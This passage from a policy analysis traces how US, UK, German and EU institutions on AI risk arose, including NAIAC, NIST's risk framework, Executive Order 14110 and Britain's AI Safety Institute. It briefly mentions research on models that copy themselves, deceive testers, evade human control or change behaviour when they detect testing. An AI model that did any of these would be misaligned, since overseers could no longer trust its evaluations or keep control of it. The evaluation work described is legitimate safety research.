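| Advice on responsibility when an AI system breaks the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Advice on opportunities in rural areas | Yes | No | Yes |

The law also includes a duty on making government more efficient, and gives health care, cybersecurity, infrastructure and disaster recovery as examples. The 2017 FUTURE bill has the same four examples in the same order, but none of them appear in the House draft's list of duties. That is hard to explain by coincidence, and somebody seems to have merged text from the FUTURE bill into the House bill between March and December 2020, though no sponsor has described when or how.

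Young and Cantwell can therefore fairly claim some credit for NAIAC, but "created" is too strong. The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020) already included a committee of that name two months before they reintroduced their own bill.

The House draft also asked NAIAC to advise on the state of the science, "including progress towards artificial general intelligence", but gave it no workforce duty. In the final list, in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, general AI is the third of 13 duties and the workforce is the fourth. The general AI duty did not grow out of the workforce duty, which the drafters added later, just below it.

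### What the law set up

The House sponsors mainly wanted the United States to lead the world in AI. The law gives the National AI Initiative four purposes: leading in research, leading in trustworthy AI, preparing the workforce, and coordinating civilian and security agencies. MeriTalk, a news site, reported that the defence bill also drew on advice from the National Security Commission on AI. The enacted text in AGORA's *National AI Initiative Act* (2021) required the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to report on AI and the workforce within two years. They published the report in November 2024, almost two years late, so even if the jobs framing dominated Washington, it did not make this work on jobs quick.

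The new White House office opened eleven days after the law passed, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *National Defense Authorization Act Propels National Strategy on AI Development* (2021). The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* makes it the federal point of contact on AI for companies, universities and non-profits that want to exchange technical information. From 2021, a researcher who wanted to warn the government about loss of control therefore had an official contact, which she would not have had in 2018. But the office's job was to coordinate, and it had no power to inspect companies or test models.

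The office, the official hub of American AI policy, was also short of people when it might have been most useful. In May 2023, half a year after ChatGPT's release, it had no permanent director. JD Supra's *How Can the US Do Better With AI* reports that NAIAC urged the president that month to fill vacant AI posts in the White House, starting with the office's director. The committee also asked for enough money for the office to carry out its mission.

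The work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) went better. NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, had been testing face recognition software for about two decades. *Federal AI Efforts Will Be Greatly Boosted by 2021 NDAA* explains that the law required NIST to write, with industry, a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It sets out how an organisation can assign responsibility for an AI system, identify what could go wrong, measure those risks and decide what to do about them.

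NIST did most of the work on its AI risk framework before ChatGPT was released, but one sentence in it advises developers to safely stop building and using a system if "catastrophic risks are present", until they can manage those risks. The advice is voluntary, and the framework doesn't explain how to find out whether a model could deceive the people testing it. Still, when the White House was deciding where to put an AI safety institute, NIST had a published text on AI risk and staff who had spent two years discussing it with companies.

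NIST's role had little to do with jobs. One finding in the March 2020 House draft was that the country lacked standards and benchmarks for evaluating AI systems before and after their release. Providing these is close to the purpose of an AI Safety Institute. The sponsors arrived at this finding through their interest in research and trustworthy products.

In the House draft, the committee that coordinates the agencies was to work on guidelines for testing "safe, and trustworthy" AI systems. The final law drops that phrase and adds "workforce" to the training programmes the committee coordinates. This doesn't necessarily mean that jobs took priority over safety, because the House draft already had a separate title on NIST and the drafters may have been cutting a repetition.

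### What NAIAC did about general AI

The law required NAIAC's first report by 1 January 2022, but the committee first met in May 2022 and reported a year later.

Its 26 members included Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic; Yll Bajraktari, who had run the staff of the National Security Commission on AI; and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions. About half of those still serving in 2024 worked for companies. Several members could have explained how fast language models were improving.

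NAIAC's *Year 1 Report* (2023) has 14 objectives and 24 recommended actions, none of which is about general AI. The closest is a proposal for an "observatory" to measure overall progress in AI around the world. The observatory could have tracked milestones, as the White House had asked its 2016 subcommittee to do, but NAIAC proposed it as something new.

Workforce was one of the report's four themes. Only one of the six actions under it was about AI's effect on the labour market, and that was a call for better data. The other five were about training civil servants, bringing technical people into government for short periods, and making it easier for foreign specialists to stay in the country. A government needs such people to test frontier models, so the workforce theme included proposals that would have helped with catastrophic risk, but NAIAC made them too late to affect what happened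 in 2023.

In October 2023 the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned on catastrophic risk, sent NAIAC a comment warning that AI systems could threaten national security within three to ten years. The group quoted the law's wording on general AI when it introduced the comment on its website (Center for AI Policy, *NAIAC Public Comment*, 2023). The group asked for licences for frontier models, a register of advanced chips, and a federal office with the power to pause dangerous projects. NAIAC's duty under the law was of some use because it gave campaigners a reason to expect a hearing, but NAIAC could only advise and could not have granted any of these requests.

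That same month, NAIAC published a two-sentence statement, *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023). NAIAC wrote that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI" and should not crowd out AI's opportunities. Both points are reasonable, but neither helps a president judge how close general AI might be.

The committee went further in another document that month, *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023), based on a public hearing in August. It places jobs under economic and social risks and covers catastrophic risks in a separate finding. It mentions long-term dangers such as a superintelligent system acting against human values, and lists remedies that experts had suggested, including "kill switches", licences for some systems, and classified research on accidental loss of control. NAIAC took several of these ideas from testimony that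 the scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had given to the Senate in July. It noted that experts disagreed about whether the risks were existential and how likely they were.

NAIAC's formal recommendations that October were more practical. *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023) called for a rapid response team, sponsored by several agencies and modelled on the teams that handle cyberattacks.

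By May 2024, NAIAC had advice for the American AI Safety Institute. After hearing from two panels of experts, the committee wrote in *AI Safety* (2024) that the evidence for catastrophic risk was "for now, largely speculative". It recommended that the institute define safety broadly, to cover simple decision systems and present harms as well as frontier models and long-term dangers. It also wanted more public money for safety research, because such work made up only about two per cent of AI research.

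NAIAC could have reported on general AI even if its members doubted the catastrophic risk, by listing each year which tasks the best systems had learned to do. The law called for advice on roughly that, but such advice is difficult to find in anything NAIAC published.

A focus on jobs doesn't explain the gap. NIST's *NAIAC* (2025) archives 33 documents that the committee produced up to October 2024. Judging by the titles, about ten are on civil rights, policing or the government's own use of AI, and only three are mainly on jobs and careers. None is on progress towards general AI. NIST also files the October statement and the findings on future risks as "non-decisional", meaning they were not formal recommendations. If some other concern kept NAIAC from its duty, civil rights is a more likely cause than employment, and Congress had specifically asked for a subcommittee on law enforcement.

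### The company commitments and the executive order

On 21 July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments at the White House to let people inside and outside the company test major new models before release, to share information about risks, and to guard their models' weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) against theft. The tests were to cover whether a model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and whether it could copy itself.

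The president's staff worked out the commitments directly with the companies. The 2020 law contributed little beyond the NIST framework, which is listed in the commitments document as an example of the standards companies might adopt together. NAIAC seems to have played no part in them. The commitments appear only once in its October findings, in a suggestion it passed on that some of them become compulsory.

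President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October, drew on more of what already existed. It required NIST to write a generative AI companion to its existing framework, and guidelines for "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Its definition of the most powerful models included those that could evade human control through deception, which brought loss of control into a legal text that placed duties on companies.

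Those duties were the only compulsory part of the order, and they relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Under the act, companies that trained a model with more than about 10²⁶ calculations had to report the training, their test results and how they protected the weights. Six years of legislating on AI had produced committees, plans and research programmes, but neither the FUTURE bill nor the 2020 act gave the government any authority over private developers.

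The order had a separate section on jobs. It directed the Council of Economic Advisers to report on AI and the labour market, and the Labor Department to examine how the government could help workers who lost their jobs to AI. Both offices already worked on employment, and the work on frontier models went to other offices. Neither set of tasks seems to have depended on the other.

The officials who worked on AI for Biden had mostly come through routes other than the automation debate. Ben Buchanan, his special adviser on AI, and Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council, had both worked at CSET, a security think tank at Georgetown. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led the White House effort, had long worked on domestic policy.

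### Who ran the AI Safety Institute

The vice-president announced the AI Safety Institute two days after the president signed the executive order on AI. A new agency would have needed an act of Congress and probably a year or more of argument, but the Commerce Department could set up an institute inside NIST at once. The ability to use an existing agency was the most useful thing the government inherited.

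NIST also brought its own ways of working to the institute. It asked organisations that wanted to join the institute's consortium to contribute expertise, models or data that would help make AI safe "through the AI RMF", its risk framework. The framework, which began as advice for companies, had become a common language for the new body. But NIST is not a regulator, and the institute could test a company's model only if the company agreed. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024.

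The leading staff came from several places:

- Elizabeth Kelly, the director, came from the National Economic Council, the president's economic policy staff.
- Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, had led the work on the risk framework at NIST.
- Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, had worked at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tested GPT-4 before its release to see whether it could copy itself and gather resources.
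- Mark Latonero, the head of international engagement, had been deputy director of the White House office that the 2020 act created.

Kelly's career is the best evidence that treating AI as a jobs problem enabled policy on catastrophic risk, but she had no earlier career in automation policy to prepare her for the institute. She was the first director of a body that tests for loss of control, and she came from the council that had co-hosted the 2016 White House workshop on AI's social and economic effects. Her work on the executive order included its provisions for workers, but those dated from 2023, and she also worked on financial regulation, competition and privacy. Her case shows that economic advisers were willing to take on catastrophic risk once the president cared about it.

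Tabassi and Latonero are better evidence that the earlier bodies mattered. NAIAC's first report thanks both for supporting the committee's work, so two of these four had worked closely with the bodies of the 2020 act before moving to the institute. The enabling view predicts personal links like this, but neither link comes from work on jobs, because one of them had been writing technical standards and the other coordinating AI policy in general.

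The knowledge of how a model might escape control came mainly from Christiano, who had learned it at a company and a non-profit. No federal office had employed people to do that work before 2023, so the delay view is right that the government lacked its own specialists and had to bring them in from outside. Its explanation, that AI had been treated as a jobs problem, is weaker, because NIST was not a labour agency, had a mandate from Congress to work on AI risk, and had been free to hire such people. NIST lacked money and anyone senior who thought loss of control was urgent.

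The AI Safety Institute remained short of money. NAIAC's *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (December 2023) called for quick funding because the executive order set such tight deadlines. In March 2024, Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million, which would pay for perhaps 40 specialists at $250,000 each, with nothing left for computing.

The sense of urgency didn't come from the earlier AI bodies either. In the autumn of 2023, the president required reports on the most powerful models while his statutory advisers warned against too much attention to existential risk. That December, leaders of the House Science Committee, including Frank Lucas, wrote to NIST to question the quality of AI safety research and how the agency planned to fund it. Lucas had co-sponsored the act that gave NIST its AI mandate and NAIAC its duty on general AI, but he evidently hadn't meant either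 provision to make catastrophic risk a priority.

Without the 2020 act, the president could still have used the Defense Production Act in 2023, called in the companies and announced an institute at NIST, which had existed since 1901. But he would have had no risk framework to build on, and NIST would have had fewer people who knew the companies. The institute might have started some months later or worked less well at first. If there had been no concern about jobs but the same interest in research and competition, the act would probably still have passed, with its general AI duty and its NIST framework, and it is hard to point to anything in the policy of 2023 that would have been missing.

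### What remained in 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the duty to report on frontier models. The company commitments had always been voluntary. Kelly left the institute within weeks, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety".

The centre was still at NIST in February 2026, when Young and Cantwell introduced a bill to give it a basis in law. More than 45 organisations had signed a letter supporting an earlier version, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*, but Congress did not pass it. The sponsors credit NAIAC's reports for some of the new bill's provisions, including one on research with American allies. They stress voluntary standards, testing and economic leadership,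 and their summary does not mention loss of control.

The White House has since returned to frontier models with a different approach. ML Strategies, a consulting firm, reports that Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 on a voluntary framework for models before their release. As in 2023, using an executive order let the president act quickly but also meant that a later president could quickly undo the policy.

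The 2020 act has outlasted the order. NIST's risk framework is still in use, and the legal basis for the coordinating office and NAIAC runs until 1 January 2031 unless Congress changes it. It is less clear how active either has been since Biden left office. In early 2026, the government's testers of frontier models still had no statute of their own. NAIAC still had a legal duty to advise on general AI but had published almost nothing on it.

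## What the United Kingdom had built by 2023 and what it had to build anew

In September 2021, British ministers gave an office of civil servants a duty on general AI much like NAIAC's. By the summer of 2023, the office had produced little public work on it. A new taskforce then built a team of AI researchers inside the government in less than three months.

Governments often assign responsibility for a problem and acquire expertise in it at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which of the two they lacked. Britain made an office responsible for the risk of losing control of AI in 2021 but acquired the expertise almost two years later. If the main problem before 2023 was that no office had this responsibility, assigning it in 2021 should have made a visible difference.

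### Why ministers created three AI bodies

In October 2017 the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti published a review, commissioned by the government, of how to grow Britain's AI industry. The Industrial Strategy, a plan for raising productivity, then made AI and data one of four "Grand Challenges". The UK government's *AI Sector Deal*, agreed with the industry in April 2018, put the review's recommendations into effect with up to £950 million from government, companies and universities. It announced three new bodies:

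- The Office for AI, a team of civil servants who would carry out the deal and coordinate AI policy across departments.
- The AI Council, a group of leading figures from companies and universities who would advise ministers and promote the industry.
- The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which would advise on the rules for using data and AI.

Jobs were a minor theme in the deal. Ministers had four broad aims for AI. Retraining and research on automation come at the very end of the fourth, after research, productivity and the ethical use of data. The deal's passages on workers are mostly about the shortage of people who can build AI, and the remedies are doctoral places and visas. The wider Industrial Strategy set aside £64 million for retraining, equal to about 7 per cent of the AI package, but that was for digital and construction skills in general. Hall and Pesenti had also left out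 robotics, the subject of much of the public worry about automation.

The ethics centre came from different concerns. Ministers gave three examples in the UK government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation*: companies could use data to manipulate people, automated decisions could be unfair or impossible to explain, and a few large firms were gaining great power over everyone else. They argued that ethical rules would build trust, which would help the industry grow. They also wanted the centre to look out for new technologies and anticipate long-term problems that needed immediate action. That would have made it a natural place for work on loss of control, and perhaps a better one than the Office for AI.

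Growth was therefore the main reason for the Office for AI and the AI Council, and trust was the main reason for the ethics centre, with jobs third at best. When a House of Lords committee asked about automation, ministers replied in the UK government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that several departments shared responsibility for planning for its effects, and named four. They were fairly relaxed about those effects, citing estimates that 7.5 per cent of British jobs were at high risk and that AI and automation would create 58 million more jobs worldwide than they displaced.

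Britain's Office for AI dealt with growth and adoption, while the people planning for automation mostly worked elsewhere. This fits poorly with both the view that treating AI as a jobs problem delayed policy on catastrophic risk and the view that it enabled such policy.

### The duty ministers assigned in 2021

The UK government's *National AI Strategy*, published by the Office for AI in September 2021, is mostly a plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower". On a page about risk near the end, it states that the government takes seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI that pursues goals people did not intend. The strategy came out 14 months before ChatGPT, when few official texts came so close to naming loss of control in the strict sense.

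Ministers attached several commitments to the statement:

- The Office for AI would coordinate work across government to assess long-term AI safety and risks. This would include evaluating the government's own technical expertise and the value of research infrastructure.
- The government would monitor progress in AI more precisely and more promptly.
- Within six months, it would set up "horizon scanning functions", or ways of looking further ahead, to make itself more aware of AI safety.
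- Over a year or more, officials would work with defence, national security and leading researchers on how to mitigate catastrophic risks.

This was about as good a list as someone worried about loss of control in 2021 could have expected from a government that didn't yet feel any urgency. The commitment to evaluate technical expertise was especially apt, since an honest evaluation would have shown ministers that they needed to hire people. But the page on risk includes no budget or staff for any of these commitments. The Office for AI was also responsible for delivering the whole strategy, and only two of the nearly 40 actions in the strategy's summary concern long-term safety or catastrophic risk.

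### What the government did about it before 2023

Ministers reported on their progress ten months later in an action plan, published as the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2022). The plan is detailed enough to cover 2,000 scholarships for conversion courses, new visas, a crop map that uses AI, and a database that helps police deal with images of child abuse. It does not mention general AI, long-term safety, catastrophic risk or horizon scanning, although the six-month deadline had passed in March.

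One item partly matches the 2021 commitments. Ministers had started a review of the country's computing needs, which has some bearing on the value of research infrastructure, but they presented it as help for innovators rather than as part of a risk assessment.

The action plan doesn't discuss workers whom AI might displace, either. It mostly covers investment, research, adoption and the supply of specialists. If the jobs framing had pushed loss of control off the agenda in 2022, the plan would probably cover displacement at length.

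Officials may have done some of the work confidentially or left it out of the progress report, particularly since the strategy gave part of it to the national security agencies. According to Stuart Russell, Foreign Office officials had concluded by 2023 that loss of control was plausible, which suggests that somebody in government was thinking about the risk. But if anyone evaluated the government's technical expertise, the results had no visible effect on whom it hired.

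The neglect has several ordinary explanations. Two departments shared responsibility for AI policy, and Britain had three prime ministers in 2022. The Office for AI had been set up to help an industry, and a team with adoption targets is unlikely to put its best people on a remote danger unless a minister keeps asking about it. None of these reasons depends on the jobs framing, but they support the more general point that an office's purpose affects how it handles a new duty.

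### The Downing Street meeting

Political interest rose quickly in the spring of 2023. In April, ministers announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in funding, according to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*. A month later Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 10 Downing Street.

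TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes a polite conversation about economic opportunities, after which Sunak surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to talk about risks. He asked why they had signed a statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and he got each of them to agree to let the taskforce test their models before release. The dates are slightly puzzling, because the meeting took place about three weeks before a speech Sunak gave on 12 June, and the statement did not come out until 30 May. Either he knew of the statement in advance or the people who described the meeting had merged two events.

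Sunak told The New York Times for *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the three executives said AI was accelerating, with profound implications for government, jobs and national security. As he remembers it, talking about jobs did not stop him from asking about extinction.

Sunak announced an agreement on "early or priority access" to models in his June speech, but officials had not settled what access meant. They first asked for the models' weights, and the companies refused. Officials then realised that they could run their planned tests through an ordinary chat interface, and privately admitted that asking for the weights had been a mistake. To stop the companies from watching the tests, the two sides agreed that the companies would keep no logs and the testers would enter no classified information.

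If the government had employed a few specialists in 2022, it might have known in advance which kind of access it needed. Instead, officials learned this by negotiating with the companies, after the prime minister had announced a deal.

The Office for AI may have helped by giving one of the three executives an earlier formal connection with the people making AI policy. Hassabis had been its adviser, according to the UK government's *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* (2021). The enabling view predicts this kind of contact, though it grew out of a deal to promote the industry. But Altman and Amodei came without any such role, and a prime minister hardly needs an introduction to the head of a company based in London.

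### The staffing figures

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the taskforce in June 2023. He chose an unusual measure of progress, its researchers' combined years of experience in frontier AI. Ministers had just renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce when it published its first progress report (2023). According to that report, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology started with one frontier AI researcher among its roughly 1,500 civil servants. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years of experience and had paused his doctorate to join in April.

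The second progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) and a later one from the AI Safety Institute continue the series:

| Date | Combined years of experience | Years added per week since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | |
| 7 September 2023 | over 50 | about 4 |
| 30 October 2023 | 150 | about 14 |
| January 2024 | 168 | fewer than 2 |

Ministers made the Office for AI responsible for assessing long-term safety in September 2021, about 21 months before Hogarth arrived. For the first 19 of those months, before Rajkumar joined, there may have been no frontier researcher on the staff. Hogarth then took 11 weeks to assemble a team with 50 years of experience, finishing less than five months after the taskforce was announced in April.

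These numbers need some care because they come from the chair, who had reason to stress how little he started with and how fast he was moving. His descriptions of the starting point also vary slightly. The first report mentions one "frontier AI researcher" in the department, the second specifies one employed full time, and in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) he writes of "just one AI researcher". The fourth report also gives Rajkumar's job as AI policy adviser to the technology secretary, so the department probably had nobody whose job was testing frontier models.

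The figure also covers only one department, so it understates how much the British state as a whole knew about AI. The armed forces had a Defence AI Centre, Downing Street had its own data science team, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, employed AI specialists. But the science department, formed in February 2023, was the one responsible for AI policy, and people elsewhere in government were of limited use to it if nobody had asked them to look at loss of control.

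Years of experience are a rough measure, because thirty people with five years each and fifteen people with ten years each both come to 150. Neither of the first two reports gives a headcount or explains how part-time staff count, which matters because Yarin Gal, the research director, kept his post at Oxford. Some early recruits did not stay long. David Krueger, a Cambridge professor, was returning to academia by early 2024, and Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in social harms who had joined in October, had given up her role as a research director. The institute's headcount of more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 is easier to interpret and suggests that most of the growth was real.

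### What the taskforce inherited and what it brought in

The taskforce inherited the science department's existing administrative arrangements. Its spending went through the department's accounts under the usual Treasury controls, and the department's most senior official was accountable for the money. Ministers answered to Parliament for its work, and the normal rules on appointments and conflicts of interest applied. Hogarth had to sell his holdings in companies that build foundation models, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023).

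It also had experienced civil servants. Its director, Ollie Ilott, came from the prime minister's private office and had run the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team in the first year of the pandemic. Downing Street's data science team helped with computing. Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, which must have made it easier to get replies from other officials.

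A government with no history of AI policy would have had nearly all of this, including the departments, accounting rules and capable private secretaries, so it does little to support the enabling view. Neither of the first two progress reports mentions the Office for AI, the AI Council or the ethics centre. Some of the civil servants Hogarth thanks may have come from the Office for AI, which would be a modest contribution from earlier AI policy.

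The technical knowledge came from outside government. The first researchers had worked at companies such as DeepMind and Microsoft, and at non-profits including Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Jade Leung, who later became the institute's chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's work on the governance of general AI. By the end of October the taskforce had 11 partner organisations, including ARC Evals, the testing team at Paul Christiano's non-profit. Apollo Research, which specialised in detecting whether a model might be deceiving its developers, worked with the taskforce on loss of control.

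Ministers modelled the AI taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020, in which Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, reported to the prime minister and used a small team of specialists to buy vaccines before anyone knew which would work. The AI taskforce was also led by an investor who reported directly to the prime minister, and it had permission to hire quickly. If an earlier programme enabled the British response of 2023, it was more likely the Vaccine Taskforce than automation policy.

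Hogarth called recruitment his hardest problem. The government couldn't match what AI companies paid, so he offered researchers the chance to join the first team in any G7 government that could evaluate frontier models. That offer depended on a prime minister who cared and companies that had promised access, and the Office for AI couldn't have promised researchers either one in 2021.

### What became of the older bodies

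There is little sign that existing British offices slowed the taskforce down, though offices sometimes fight to keep a new issue for themselves. On 26 April 2023 the minister for AI told the AI Council about recent announcements, including the taskforce, according to the council's minutes (AI Council, 2023). The minutes read like a briefing on a decision already taken, although members may have heard about the idea earlier.

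The AI Council held its last meeting on 21 June, three days after ministers announced Hogarth's appointment. The UK government's *AI Council* page describes the council's role as supporting the growth of AI and promoting its use. Its members' terms were ending, and ministers invited them to stay on as individual advisers. Earlier that year, Tony Blair and William Hague had called for ministers to replace the council.

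The ethics centre's advisory board closed in September without a public announcement. Ministers had promised in 2018 to give the centre a basis in law "as soon as possible", but The Record reports that the idea fell out of favour as governments changed. Neil Lawrence, the board's interim chair, had "strong suspicions" about the closure but said nobody discussed it with him beforehand, according to Computer Weekly (2023). The centre's staff kept working in the science department, and in February 2024 ministers renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The Office for AI joined the department's policy staff and lost its separate name.

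None of the older bodies had legal powers, a large budget or a minister determined to defend it, so they were easy to bypass. The same weaknesses had made them unlikely to do much about loss of control over AI.

### The institute that followed

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Markson (2023) reports in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the institute took over the safety research, while the department kept the taskforce's other jobs of finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening British capabilities. The people working on catastrophic risk no longer had to promote AI as well, as the Office for AI had done.

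The institute has since become one of the largest government bodies of its kind. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that it had about 100 staff and £360 million in funding, and that it was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. Its researchers also study whether models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour.

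The gaps are mostly legal. The institute, called the AI Security Institute since February 2025, still relies on companies to cooperate, and they don't tell it how they train their best systems. In 2024 a new Labour government told Parliament it would legislate to put the institute on a statutory footing, much as ministers had once promised for the ethics centre. Two years later the institute still had no regulatory power. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder. It remains part of the science department but has kept its link with Downing Street. In September 2026 Leung became its vice-chair and also security adviser to a new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

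### What the speed of 2023 implies about the delay

One reading of the British figures is that the delay could be made up quickly. The government had almost no specialists in June 2023, but by the end of October it had a team ready to demonstrate loss of human control to foreign ministers at Bletchley. If neglect can be repaired in a few months, its cause matters less. Even a defender of the delay view would have to accept that, once a prime minister wanted the missing expertise, Britain needed months rather than years to acquire it.

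The other reading, less favourable to the government, is that it could have started recruiting earlier. Gal and Krueger were already at British universities, and DeepMind was in London. If Hogarth could recruit so many people in 11 weeks, somebody could presumably have recruited a few of them in the preceding 21 months. Ten researchers on £145,000 a year, the most that institute staff below its senior leaders could earn in 2026, would have cost only about £2.5 million in salaries over that period. Ministers said in July 2022 that they had invested over £2.3 billion in AI since 2014, roughly 900 times as much.

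The second reading probably overstates how much was available in 2021. Two of the taskforce's partners were founded later, the Center for AI Safety in 2022 and Apollo Research in 2023. Researchers would also have been harder to recruit before ChatGPT, when the work would have looked like a detour from a promising career. A small team was still feasible, because anyone in Britain could pay to use GPT-3 from late 2021, and the institute's later tests needed little more than the ability to put questions to a model.

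How quickly the institute hired is also a poor measure of the delay's effect. A team that started in 2021 would have had two years to develop tests, and learning to test takes longer than hiring. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME in early 2025 that the science of evaluations was not yet strong enough to rule out all risks. Two more years of work by ten people might not have changed that, since the companies had many more researchers on the problem. But ministers would have had a team to consult when GPT-4 appeared, and perhaps a clearer idea of what to demand from the three executives in May 2023.

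There is a stronger case for blaming a lack of political priority than a lack of ownership. The Office for AI was formally responsible from September 2021, but that alone produced no visible specialists. Sunak's interest produced them within months, in a unit that had not previously been responsible for the subject. Formal responsibility might have counted for more if ministers had given the office ten posts and a deadline, and someone had checked whether it was met.

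## How Germany, the European Union and the OECD compare

Germany is a better test of how worry about jobs affected later AI policy than Britain or the United States. Its labour ministry opened an AI office in 2020 to study work, whereas neither of the other two countries founded its main AI offices because of worry about jobs. The European Union and the OECD also gave employment a formal place in their early AI policy. If the focus on jobs delayed policy on catastrophic risk, the places that focused most on jobs should have been the slowest to act on that risk. If it enabled such policy, their work-related bodies should have had a part in it.

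### The German labour ministry's AI observatory

In 2018 the ministry founded a think tank on digital work, known in English as the Policy Lab Digital, Work & Society, which opened the AI observatory in Berlin on 3 March 2020. Bitkom (2020), the digital industry's association, welcomed the observatory the same day. Bitkom's chief executive expected AI to help doctors with diagnoses and take over routine bookkeeping, and wanted a more sober debate because, in the chief executive's view, AI produces irrational fears.

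The ministry told MPs in a written answer (Bundestag, *Denkfabrik Digitale Arbeitsgemeinschaft*, 2025) that the observatory's central task is to study how AI affects productivity, the quality of work, skills, inequality and the way people work with machines. Staff also look for early signs that new policy is needed and develop tools with companies, including software for human oversight of AI. Such oversight presumably means letting an employee check or overrule an automated decision.

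The observatory belongs to a ministry department and relies heavily on outside partners. The ministry declined to name the individual experts, because checking five and a half years of names would take too long, but it listed their organisations, which include the trade union federation, the pension insurer, several accident insurers, an economic research institute and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. Most of these organisations have expertise in workplaces, as the delay view would predict, but the observatory also had access to computer scientists.

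The department could also watch for new developments. By 2025 it had its own horizon-scanning tool, which used AI to search several million data sources, and it could commission scenarios and in-depth studies. *KI-Indikatoren für das KI-Observatorium des BMAS* (Maham and Semenova, 2022), written for the observatory, used Twitter data to find the main voices and trends in the German-language debate about AI. The best German evidence for the delay view is that a team like this could have tracked what the newest models were able to do, but its ministry wanted to know about work.

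The best evidence for the enabling view comes from the same Bundestag answer. The ministry told MPs that the observatory's parent department took part in the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and actively contributed to the G7's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers. So a department set up to deal with digital work also worked on texts about advanced AI.

The department's contribution may have been small. The ministry did not explain what it was, and was answering MPs who had asked what the think tank did. The ministry's list of laws also includes one on COVID-19 and a directive on child sexual abuse, which suggests that much of the involvement was routine consultation between ministries. The ministry did not credit the observatory itself with any part in either text.

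Work was never the main theme of German AI policy either. In its review of AI in Germany, the OECD describes a national strategy that aims for growth, competitiveness and responsible development, with the research, economics and labour ministries sharing responsibility. A parliamentary inquiry produced about 800 pages on AI in October 2020. It split its detailed study among six groups, including one on work, education and research, but none was dedicated to long-term risk.

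After ChatGPT's release, the research ministry wrote the next plan, the Bundesregierung's *Aktionsplan Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023). It describes the debate about bans and a moratorium as one of three public reactions, alongside optimism and indifference. The labour ministry stayed focused on the workplace, and its 250 events on using AI there reached more than 2,300 businesses in 2023 and 2024. Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Roadmap Künstliche Intelligenz* makes the labour ministry jointly responsible for a 2029 target that more than half of smaller manufacturers use AI in their core processes.

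When the opposition asked about AI and jobs, it also did not ask whether people could keep control of advanced systems. In January 2024 Friedrich Merz, who became chancellor the next year, and his parliamentary group put 39 questions to the government in the Bundestag's *Künstliche Intelligenz und die Zukunft der Arbeit*. They asked about skills, social insurance and the observatory's budget.

Germany was slow in some respects. It did not announce a testing institute when Britain and the United States did. Left party MPs complained in the Bundestag's *Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz im Geschäftsbereich der Bundesregierung* (2025) that the government should have published details of the authorities responsible under the AI Act by August 2025.

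France shows that a labour ministry's interest in AI doesn't prevent a country from setting up a body to test it. The French labour ministry founded LaborIA, a laboratory on AI and work, with the computing institute Inria in 2021. In January 2025 France announced a national institute to evaluate advanced AI, and Inria is one of its members. Inria's role in both is only weak evidence that the focus on jobs enabled policy on catastrophic risk, because Inria is large enough that it would probably have joined the new institute anyway.

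### Jobs in the EU's 2018 strategy

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018) had three pillars: investment, jobs, and an ethical and legal framework. TU Delft's *EU Communication on AI* summarises the second as preparing for social and economic change by modernising education, anticipating changes in the labour market and adapting social protection.

The EU has little power over schools, wages or welfare. *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2019), by the German think tank cep, describes the second pillar as a call for member states to adapt their own systems, and argues that the EU had no reason to pay for retraining. The EU does have strong powers to regulate products sold across its single market, so the third pillar could become law in a way that the second could not, regardless of the Commission's views on robots.

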